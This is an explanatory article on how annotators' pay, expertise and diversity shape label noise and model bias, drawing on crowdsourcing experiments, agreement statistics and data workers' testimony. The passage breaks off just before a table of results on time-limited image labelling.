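# How annotators' pay, expertise and diversity affect label noise and model bias

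## How people's judgements become training data

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have judged. A filter for abusive posts learns from posts that people have marked as offensive or harmless, a system that reads scans learns from scans that doctors have read, and a chat assistant learns partly from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. The people who make these judgements are called annotators, or raters when they compare a chat assistant's answers. Each judgement is a label, and the people who label a dataset are its annotator pool. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model has no independent way to check what is offensive or what a scan shows, so it learns from careless or lopsided labels just as it learns from good ones. The labels depend a good deal on what the annotators earn, what they know and who they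 are.

### One tweet, five annotators

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built a dataset of English tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter protests. One of them reads "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". (The researchers changed the wording slightly so that nobody could trace the writer.)

In written instructions, the researchers defined offensive language as profanity, or rude, violent or vulgar wording intended to insult or debase a person or group. Sarcasm counted if the writer meant it to hurt, and everything else was "normal". They asked annotators to set their own opinions and politics aside. Then they posted the tweets in batches of five on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where five native English speakers from the US judged each tweet. Each batch included a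 hidden gold question, a tweet whose label three linguists had already agreed on. If a worker got it wrong, the researchers threw out the batch, and at the end they removed all work by anyone who scored below 70% on the gold questions.

Three annotators called the Fox News tweet not offensive and two called it offensive, so a majority vote would label it "not offensive" in the dataset. To build a classifier, the researchers further trained BERT, an older language model from Google, to predict the dataset's labels, then tested it on tweets they had held back.

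The annotators were unanimous on about 42% of the 10,753 tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. The researchers had deliberately picked many hard cases. They trained five classifiers on an earlier dataset of labelled tweets, ran them over the tweets they had collected, and chose equal numbers on which the classifiers agreed, mostly agreed and were split. The researchers estimated that annotators would have been unanimous on 69% of the 400,000 tweets in the original collection, split four to one on 19% and three to two on 12%.

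Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier on 900 tweets whose labels had won by three votes to two. It scored 0.639 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for a classifier trained on 900 unanimous tweets. When they replaced the three-to-two labels with random ones, the score fell to 0.505, so the narrow majorities carried information. This result does not show whether the two losing votes were considered judgements or slips. After reading the tweets, the researchers thought most of the disagreement was genuine, because many of the contested tweets were rhetorical questions or replies that made little sense without the conversation around them.

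The voting rule also affects which labels end up in the training data. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues had three or more people sort each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language or neither. With three options a vote can end without a majority, and the researchers left those tweets unlabelled. A majority labelled 5% of the tweets as hate speech, but the annotators were unanimous on only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would have cut the hate speech category to about a quarter of its size.

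### What the dataset keeps

Most projects keep only the majority label, which discards the judgements of the two people who found the Fox News tweet offensive. A soft label records the share of votes for each option, here 60% "not offensive" and 40% "offensive", and the model learns to predict those shares. A project can also keep every individual label with an identifier for the person who gave it, so that a model can learn how each annotator tends to judge. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on learning from disagreement and describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise towards predicting it.

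Keeping individual labels puts annotators' privacy at risk. Leonardelli and colleagues left workers' identifiers out of their dataset so that nobody could infer a particular person's preferences or biases. Without the identifiers, users of the dataset can't check whether the same few people kept dissenting.

### Who does the labelling

For two decades, Mechanical Turk was the best-known open platform for this work. Businesses and researchers, known as requesters, posted tasks, and workers chose which to do, often for a few cents each, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*. More than 500,000 people signed up. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes joining in 2015, when illness made working from home necessary, and relying on the platform as a full-time job. Amazon closed Mechanical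 Turk on September 30, 2026. Prolific is a similar platform.

People choose whether to join a platform, so its workers are rarely representative of any wider population. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) report in *CrowdWorkSheets* that women made up over 60% of annotators in the United States, while in most of the world the workers were disproportionately men. Beck (2023) reports in *Quality aspects of annotated data* that 48% of the people who labelled one large set of English tweets for hate speech lived in Venezuela. Leonardelli and colleagues trained their five sorting classifiers on that dataset, so those annotators' judgements helped to decide which tweets the American annotators saw.

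Outsourcing firms instead hire annotators as staff or contractors, train them on a client's instructions and sell the client the finished labels. For other tasks, developers hire specialists, such as doctors to classify images of skin cancer. Beck notes that specialists are expensive and scarce, and that developers can come to trust their labels too much.

Researchers often give little thought to which annotators they choose. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field mostly treats annotators as interchangeable, selecting them for past accuracy, speed and agreement with others. They also found a shift towards having people check a model's proposed labels, and they worry that checkers will drift towards the model's answers.

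### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report how far their annotators agreed. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. An agreement coefficient corrects for that. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out the common ones, of which the simplest is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

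Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts. Both call 20 of them offensive and 60 harmless. They disagree on the other 20, and each annotator calls ten of those offensive. They therefore agree on 80% of the posts. Each calls 30% of the posts offensive, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree fully and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

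If offensive posts were rarer, the two annotators might flag the same 5 posts, pass the same 75, and split on 20 as before. They would still agree on 80%, but chance agreement would rise to 74.5% and kappa would drop to 0.22. A low kappa can therefore reflect an imbalanced dataset as much as poor work.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by comparing every pair of annotators on each item. In the vote counts that Leonardelli and colleagues published, 71% of pairs agree, against 55% expected by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36. It would probably be higher on tweets not selected for difficulty. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can also handle missing labels and graded scales. On one widely used scale from 1977, 0.36 counts as "fair", but James points out that such cut-offs are not universally accepted, and critics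 find them too rigid for subjective tasks.

A low agreement coefficient does not show why annotators disagreed, and annotators who all shared the same mistaken view would score close to 1.

### What a label is made of

A label can miss the one wanted because the annotator slipped, because the annotator (or a whole group of annotators) consistently judges differently, or because the post supports more than one reading. It helps to write this as a sum:

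label = item's value + group tendency + personal tendency + error

When an annotator rates offensiveness from 0 to 10, the score can be split into four parts. The first is the item's value, which is the score the dataset's creators want. For a factual question this is the truth, and for offensiveness it might be the average judgement of the people the dataset is supposed to represent. The group tendency is how far members of the annotator's group score above or below that value on average. The personal tendency is how far the annotator usually departs from the group's average, and the error is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

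*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller version of this model, with invented examples in which two people each label a remark twice. One always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and the other never does, and both stand by their answers. Both think sarcasm is offensive, but one consistently misses it in "Whatever you say, boss". One changes answers on "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because of a lapse of attention. Both waver on "Oh, that's just perfect" because nobody can tell without context how the speaker meant it.

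That last case is ambiguity, which has no separate term in the sum above but appears as wider personal differences and more wavering on that item. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) counts ambiguity among the causes of random error, whereas Chew and colleagues give it a separate term. Chew and colleagues' approach seems better for contested posts. Collecting more labels measures the split on an ambiguous post more precisely but does not make the post clearer.

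What more labels can and cannot fix is easiest to see with numbers. Say a post's value is 5 for a population that is half group A and half group B, and that A's members score it one point lower on average and B's one point higher. The annotator pool is four-fifths A. Personal tendencies have a standard deviation of 1 point and errors 1.5. With five annotators in those proportions, the average score typically lands about 0.8 points away from the pool's own long-run average. With 500 annotators that shrinks to 0.08. If the original five label the post a hundred times each, which also makes 500 labels, it shrinks only to about 0.45, because their errors cancel but their personal tendencies stay. And in every case the long-run average is 4.4, not 5. More labels from the same people shrink the error, more people from the same pool shrink the personal tendencies as well, and neither touches the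 lean that comes from the mix of groups. Only a different pool, or a different weighting of its members, does that. (With yes-or-no votes the arithmetic is less kind, since a majority can settle firmly on the wrong answer.)

Separating these terms in real data requires more than one label per person on the same item. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a proof for two-option labels that compares how often two different annotators disagree on an item with how often one annotator contradicts an earlier answer. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, the first rate minus the second equals half the variance between annotators' own average answers, so the gap is zero if no annotator has a lasting view that differs from the others'. Annotators who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, which would inflate the gap.

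Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In the tweet dataset, two different annotators disagreed 29% of the time. If those annotators contradicted themselves at a similar rate, much of their disagreement did not reflect stable differences of opinion. But no worker judged the same tweet twice, so the claim that the disagreement was mostly genuine remains plausible and untested.

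Chew and colleagues had better data for this purpose. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the labels and the reasons behind them, including their own, without knowing who had given which. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the statistical model's scale). When they counted only the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). Whether the errors seemed to come from hard items or from differences between annotators therefore depended on how an error was defined. The study had only four annotators and one task, which limits general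 conclusions, but it gives good reason to ask whose standard defines an error before counting errors.

An annotator's consistent tendency may also reflect ignorance rather than a legitimate point of view. Someone without medical knowledge, for example, may mislabel the same health claim every time. These errors are label noise, even though they are as stable as any opinion. Chew and colleagues therefore treat stable patterns of disagreement as evidence, but not proof, of real differences in interpretation.

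### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate's average and the true value, like the 0.6 points in the example above. In ordinary speech it means prejudice against a person or group. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that people who build datasets often slide from the first meaning to the second. If the pool's average counts as the truth, an annotator far from that average is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. An annotator who belongs to the group that a post attacks may understand the post better than the others do, in which case any prejudice may lie in the average.

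Model bias is a consistent tendency in a trained model's outputs to favour some groups' judgements or penalise some groups' speech. It can arise purely from which people were sampled as annotators, and still affect particular people when the model removes their posts.

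## What payment does to the accuracy of labels

Annotators who get distracted, or who hurry to earn a decent hourly rate, make mistakes that more careful reading would have prevented. Dataset builders can try to prevent those mistakes by paying more, but experiments on whether this works seem to conflict, partly because "paying more" can mean different things. An employer can raise the pay per task, for instance from 50 cents to $1.50, or add a performance-based payment, a bonus that annotators get only if their work reaches a stated level of quality. Better pay may also attract different people, or keep people who would otherwise have quit, so the labels could improve without anyone working harder.

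### More work, but not better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk in which workers on higher pay did more tasks but were no more accurate. In one task, workers had to put shuffled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order, as Watts described in a lecture covered in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. The researchers placed each worker in one of three pay grades without telling them. According to Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, workers earned a fixed sum for each task and could do as many as they liked.

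Yin and colleagues do not find this surprising, because workers who earn the same sum for every finished task make more money by doing a barely acceptable job and moving on than by taking extra care. Mason and Watts had another explanation, based on asking workers afterwards what the task should have paid. Workers named sums above what they had received, and the better-paid workers named higher sums. Their pay seemed to set their idea of fair pay, so the better-paid workers felt no better rewarded than the others.

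Mason and Watts also compared paying workers for each unit of work (a piece rate) with paying them only for completing a whole set (a quota). The quota produced better work for less money.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether workers judge a payment against an earlier one. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, for one cent each plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target. In one version, the target was to find all five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no detectable effect on the quality of the work when it was the same for both tasks, but changing it between tasks did. Relative to workers who stayed on 32 cents, those whose bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 found about 0.76 fewer differences on the second task. Those whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 found about 0.3 more, relative to workers who stayed on 4.

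Every group in that experiment could earn some bonus, so it left open whether a bonus is better than none.

### A dollar for finding typos

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) compared guaranteed bonuses with bonuses that depended on performance. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words and offered 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to find and correct them. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar whatever they did. Others learned that they would get the dollar if they found 75% of the typos that other workers found. A control group heard nothing about extra money.

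Workers found about 1.3 more typos on average with either the flat pay rise or the quality bonus. The flat rise cost $1.50 per worker and the bonus scheme cost 97 cents, because fewer than half of the workers earned the $1 bonus.

The success of the flat rise appears to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues attribute it to workers' fear of rejection. On Mechanical Turk, requesters could refuse to pay for work they disliked, which also damaged the worker's approval rating, and most did not say how good the work had to be. Higher pay gives workers in that position more to lose, and so more reason to take care. To test this, the researchers told half of the workers that they would be paid if they found a single typo. Among workers who were not offered extra money, this guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5, slightly more than the extra dollar had added.

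The same fear of rejection could also explain why pay made no difference in some studies. In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, higher pay made Mechanical Turk workers more satisfied and less likely to drop out, but did not improve their performance. The researchers argue that the risk of rejection keeps quality high even when pay is very low. If workers already do an easy task about as well as they can, extra money can't improve their work much. They have plenty of room to improve at a task like proofreading for an unknown number of typos.

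Ho and colleagues next varied the threshold for the bonus. Workers found 1.1 more typos when they had to find 25% of the typos that others found, and 1.2 more when they had to find 75%, though the statistical evidence for the first gain was weaker. Requiring 100% brought no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. The wording also mattered. A quarter of the 20 typos is five, but workers who had to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25%. Workers didn't know the total, so those given a percentage may have thought they needed to find more than five.

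The size of the bonus mattered more. A 5-cent bonus on top of the 50-cent base pay had no effect. Larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns, and overall each extra dollar of bonus was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. This accounts for two of the earlier negative results. Shaw, Horton and Chen saw little improvement from bonuses in 2011, but they offered only 3 cents on top of 30. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was already four times the base pay, so raising it may have had little effect.

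In a second task, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures and said whether the pictures in each pair matched exactly. Those who earned $1.50 did better than those who earned 50 cents, whether they knew about the extra dollar in advance or got it as a surprise. Workers who earned 50 cents plus a dollar for getting 80% right did better still, and this scheme could never cost more than paying everyone $1.50.

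### When extra effort does not help

The bonus did not clearly improve accuracy on two other tasks. Ho and colleagues asked 220 workers to transcribe two pages of handwriting, and offered some of them an extra dollar for getting 90% of the words right on a page the researchers chose. Workers without the bonus already averaged 95.2%, which left little room for improvement. On the harder page, workers offered the bonus scored 93.5% and the others scored 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

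The other task was to transcribe ten short recordings of people with heavy accents. The 400 workers' accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left plenty of room for improvement. The researchers tried accuracy thresholds of 80%, 85% and 90% for earning the bonus, but none of them helped, probably because an extra dollar doesn't help a worker make out an unclear word.

Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. They used time as a rough measure of effort. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in the proofreading task and 0.17 more correct answers in the picture task. In the handwriting and audio tasks, slower workers were not significantly more accurate. The researchers therefore suggest running a small, cheap pilot at a fixed rate before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

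This check can mislead, because people who take longer may also be more conscientious or skilled, and the pattern comes from only four tasks. Piloting the bonus itself would be a more direct test. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying participants in studies of how people make decisions with AI, recommends such pilots and warns that a large bonus may not improve the work.

### Choosing between quick and careful work

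Ho and colleagues express their explanation as a formula. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that gives the highest value of

U(q) = p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay and b is the bonus. The two probabilities are how likely the worker thinks each payment is for work of quality q, and c(q) is the time and trouble that work takes. The standard economic model leaves out the worker's doubt about receiving base pay, so in that model raising guaranteed pay would not affect quality.

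Suppose a worker can proofread an article quickly, at a cost of 10 cents' worth of effort, or carefully, at a cost of 40. The worker expects a requester to accept quick work 70% of the time and careful work 95% of the time. Quick work has a 10% chance of earning the bonus and careful work a 60% chance. These invented numbers give the following values, in cents:

| Payment offered | Quick work | Careful work | Better choice |
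|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 25 | 7.5 | Quick |
| 50 cents plus a 5-cent bonus | 25.5 | 10.5 | Quick |
| 50 cents plus a $1 bonus | 35 | 67.5 | Careful |
| $1.50 | 95 | 102.5 | Careful |
| $1.50, guaranteed | 140 | 110 | Quick |

At a base pay of 50 cents, careful work costs the worker 30 cents more than quick work but raises the expected base pay by only 12.5 cents, so the bonus has to cover the other 17.5 cents. Careful work raises the chance of earning the bonus by 50 percentage points, so any bonus above 35 cents is enough. If careful listening barely changed the chance of earning the bonus, as with the accented recordings, even a large bonus would do little to encourage it. If quick work were almost sure to earn the bonus, as with easy handwriting, the employer would be paying extra for the same work.

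The last row fits the experiment less well. The differences that Ho and colleagues report imply that, among workers with guaranteed base pay, those who got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more typos than those who did not, whereas the model predicts no increase. Perhaps the workers did not fully believe the guarantee, or perhaps they responded to generous treatment by working more carefully. Ho and colleagues doubt that gratitude explains their results, because in the picture task a surprise dollar worked no better than an advertised one. But workers could also be grateful for good pay they knew about from the start.

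### Clear rules, better evidence or more money

An annotator may also get labels wrong because the instructions are vague. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested better instructions and a bonus in the same experiment. They recruited 307 people on Prolific to decide whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free. One group had only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. A second group had detailed rules, which excluded steps, allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required a handrail on any ramp. A third group had a shorter version of the rules that left out the measurement and the handrail. The researchers offered some people in each group a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

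Annotators with the full rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 76.8% with the shorter rules and 74.9% with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference, as people who could earn it were 80.1% accurate and the others 78.2%. The gain was statistically significant only under the full rules, where the bonus group reached 86.7%, the highest accuracy in the experiment.

The £3 bonus was large relative to the base pay. Laux and colleagues give the base pay both as £4.50 an hour and as £4.50 for the study, which took less than five minutes on average. The bonus was therefore either more than eight times the base pay or two-thirds of it. But a check of ten answers measures accuracy only roughly. An annotator who is right 75% of the time would pass it about 53% of the time, and improving to 80% would raise that to about 68%. That improvement would increase the annotator's expected bonus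 by only about 45p.

The advantage of the rules may partly reflect how errors were counted, because one of the researchers had decided the correct answers by applying the full rules. An annotator with only the general standard might reasonably think that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would have counted that as an error. A bonus can't make annotators follow a handrail rule they haven't been told about. For a dataset builder who wants exactly those rules applied, such answers are still label noise, and writing the rules down is the way to remove it.

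Fact-checking gave a similar result. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's chat assistant were accurate, concentrating on sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. They offered some people a bonus as large as their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right. Accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be chance. The bonus did seem to help on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, which people also found harder. Accuracy on these rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely statistically significant. Showing people search results and relevant quotations, with no bonus, raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, and adding the bonus brought no further gain.

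*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent trials, found that people offered a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate than those who weren't. The 2,784 participants each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and put in errors on purpose. Half of the participants could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

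Beck and colleagues suggest that people were already doing their best, that the bonus was too small, or that it seemed out of reach. The last two are plausible because someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5p, or about 4% of the fee, which is proportionally less than the 5-cent bonus that failed in the proofreading task. Lack of knowledge also seems to have limited accuracy. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the definitions. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

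Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and this small amount of extra work led them to mark fewer figures as wrong. If one answer takes more work than the others and earns nothing extra, annotators will tend to avoid it. This biases the labels in one direction, and collecting more of them doesn't correct it.

### Paying by gold questions

An ordinary labelling project does not know the right answers in advance, so it cannot directly measure accuracy to award a bonus for it. It can instead pay the bonus to annotators who do well on hidden gold questions, whose answers are already known. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, worked out mathematically how well such a contract can perform.

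In one model, an annotator chooses how much effort to put in, and the company cannot see the choice. The company estimates the annotator's effort from their answers to n gold questions and pays a bonus on top of base pay if the estimate is high enough. Because annotators dislike risk, the company has to pay them a little more to make up for the chance that a careful annotator misses the bonus through bad luck.

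Annotators adjust their effort to the test, so making it longer does not quickly solve this problem. If their effort stayed fixed, the chance of a careful annotator failing would fall exponentially as n grew. But once a longer test makes careful annotators almost certain to pass, they can ease off a little and still probably pass. The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort where it wants it, but annotators will then work close to the pass mark, where luck still matters.

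Liu and colleagues compared the company's results with an ideal case in which it controls effort directly. They proved that the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, and that no contract of this kind can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 10 gold questions to 100 would reduce the shortfall by a factor of about 4.5. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred.

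They also recommend that gold questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. They worked with preference data, or records of which of two answers a rater prefers. They used a reward model, which is trained on such records to score answers, and selected the comparisons about which it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human choice on more than 90% of those comparisons.

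In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, Liu and colleagues compared these realistic questions with the more obvious checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". The realistic questions produced a wider accuracy gap on the remaining items between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one. They were therefore better at identifying careful annotators, but the comparison does not show whether a bonus would have made anyone more careful. Questions chosen for their clear answers are also likely to be easy, so an annotator could pass them all and still lack the knowledge for the hard items.

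A payment rule that works for factual questions can do harm when opinions differ. If the tweet about setting fire to Fox News had been a gold question, two of its five annotators would have failed it for giving their honest judgement. Paying annotators to agree with one another carries the same risk. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes, and Yin and colleagues report that the two that improved quality tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers. If annotators were paid this way to judge whether something is offensive, the scheme would reward those who hid a minority view.

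### Who takes the job and who stays

Ho and colleagues designed the picture experiment so that the level of pay would not affect who took part. They paid workers 5 cents to join a pool, then randomly assigned each one to a version of the task and hid the other versions. Otherwise most people would have chosen the version that paid $1.50, and the researchers could not have told whether pay changed how hard people worked or which people did the work.

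Pay can affect who chooses to work on a task. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, a review, notes that Mechanical Turk let workers sort tasks by pay. It suggests that better pay may attract people who depend on the platform for much of their income, but may also attract more workers of every kind. *Creation of Reliable Relevance Judgments in Information Retrieval Systems Evaluation Experimentation*, a review of studies in which people judge search results, describes research that found more qualified workers on better-paid tasks and more careless ones on badly paid tasks. High pay sometimes attracted dishonest workers too, so employers still needed strict quality checks.

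Workers describe a more direct effect of low pay. One person quoted in *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* said that people aim for a decent hourly income, and that if a task is underpaid "they will probably rush through". Robertson and Yoon's experiment in *You Get What You Pay For* supports this account, finding that both the level of pay and the payment rule substantially affected Mechanical Turk workers' effort and attention.

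The effect of pay may depend on where workers live. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) cites earlier studies in which raising pay to $10 an hour, from $4 in one case and 20 cents in another, improved the data from participants in India but not in the US. *The Relationship Between Motivation, Monetary Compensation, and Data Quality* (Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig, 2015) also compared workers in the two countries. According to the *Systems Perspective* review, it found that pay generally didn't affect how consistently people answered related questions, which is one measure of quality.

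Another comparison of the two countries seems to show the opposite. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* found that money had a stronger advantage over psychological incentives, such as appeals to social norms, in rich Western countries. But in one of its experiments, workers in India and the US earned an extra cent for every 20 images they rated. This bonus rewards speed and persistence, so workers could respond strongly to it without becoming more accurate.

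Higher pay has a clearer effect on whether people finish than on how well they perform. Ritchey and colleagues recruited 225 people on Prolific for two short learning games and a later survey, at either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour. About 40% of the lower-paid people dropped out, compared with 23% of the higher-paid. People on higher hourly pay also scored slightly better in the games, but the correlation was weak (0.16), and the games were not labelling tasks.

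When annotators drop out, the mix of people in the pool can change as well as its size. If low pay drives away more people from one group than from another, the average label may shift even though each remaining annotator judges as before. Ritchey and colleagues could not check for this because they asked about age and sex in the final survey, which about a third of the participants never filled in.

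## How low-paid labelling work goes wrong in practice

In the experiments on payment, researchers changed one or two conditions at a time and knew the right answers. People who label for a living may face low pay, tight deadlines, vague rules and unfamiliar subjects all at once, and outsiders rarely see the labels they produce. Most of the evidence about their work therefore comes from workers' testimony, and only a small part from measurements of error.

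### What annotators earn

Kenyan annotators often earn just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). The UN's trade and development body reported in 2025 that many skilled AI workers in Kenya and Uganda earned less than $2 an hour (Outsource Accelerator, *Kenyan, Ugandan AI workers face low pay despite expertise*). A Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms told the news agency AFP that they pay 5 to 25 cents a task (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). The same article reports that Remotasks, a platform owned by the American labelling company Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the local minimum wage, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

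*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. The median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they earned anything for such time. For someone on the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the effective hourly wage to about $13.60. Eight hours, which a quarter of respondents exceeded, reduce it to about $11.80.

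Specialists earn much more. Outlier, another Scale AI platform, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. Mercor, which hires professionals to write and grade material for AI companies, claims to pay an average of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day each, or an hour and a half of work at the claimed rate, so high hourly pay does not necessarily mean a full-time income.

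Advertised rates vary widely even for similar work. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical offers in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These figures come from a job board's count of advertisements, and nobody knows how many people earned those rates.

### How working conditions produce bad labels

Yin and colleagues pointed out that a fixed payment per task rewards speed. An annotator who spends three minutes on each task instead of two in order to check the answer earns a third less per hour.

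Workers paid by the hour often face this pressure too, because many employers set an expected time for each task. In the American survey, 69% of respondents had such targets, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One worker at Telus, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would earn only five minutes' pay, so the hourly wage was in effect a piece rate.

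An annotator who spends five minutes on a three-hour video has less than 3% of its running time to review it, so they will miss many violations but wrongly flag few, and the labels will be biased towards "acceptable".

A former Outlier worker said that some tasks expired after an hour and then paid nothing, and that others paid only if the worker made an AI system misbehave within two hours. A worker near the end of those two hours has a strong reason to report a trivial lapse by the system as real misbehaviour.

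Many workers also don't know how their employer judges them. Only 14% of respondents found the standards completely clear, and some said that reviewers rejected work without explanation. An annotator who isn't told why an answer failed has to guess what the reviewer wants, and may start to give that answer instead of an honest one. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business recalled being marked down by a reviewer with no such expertise. The worker said that managers often avoided handling appeals properly and told people to raise their average by submitting more good work. Germany's development agency, which drew on more than 35 expert interviews, also describes uncertainty among data workers under software that monitors and evaluates them (GIZ, 2026).

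Employers often assign work that annotators don't feel ready to do. In the survey, 46% said this happened at least several times a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could then rate an answer about a drug highly for its clear writing and miss a dangerous dose.

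Experience is also easily lost. Respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. The median alone does not prove high turnover, because a fast-growing industry will have many recent recruits even if few people leave. The vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association says in Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* that employers have little reason to pay more, because so many people are waiting to replace those who quit. Annotators can lose the benefit of their experience even if they stay. One American worker had become good at judging a chatbot's accuracy and tone, but then, without warning, the employer began assigning different tasks every day.

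Exhaustion probably adds to the errors. The association's vice-president told AFP about spending whole days outlining wounds in crime-scene photographs without mental health support. Koebler interviewed a Kenyan who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day and then started a second job. These accounts are strong evidence of harm to the workers, but nobody checked the labels those workers produced.

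The American survey has the same limit, because it recorded opinions about deadlines and training and did not count wrong answers. The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which may have attracted the most dissatisfied workers. Each of these conditions could plausibly lead to bad labels, and that fits the experiments on payment, but the survey cannot show how many labels are wrong as a result.

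### How much a time limit costs

Workers at Chinese subcontractors each handled up to 26,000 videos a day, according to The Decoder's summary of an investigation by the news site Rest of World. In a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 1.7 seconds per video.

*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can label images at about that speed, with the aim of making pay fairer. Requesters usually pay a flat sum based on an estimate of how long a task takes, so slow workers earn less per hour than intended and fast ones earn more. A time limit would even out workers' times, and so their hourly pay, provided it did not make the labels less accurate.

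The researchers recruited 30 people on Prolific, showed them examples of ten dog breeds and required them to identify at least 27 of 30 practice photographs. Each person then labelled 250 more. The photograph disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. The researchers also drew small sets of annotators from each group and kept only the images on which enough of them chose the same breed. The results for sets of three were:

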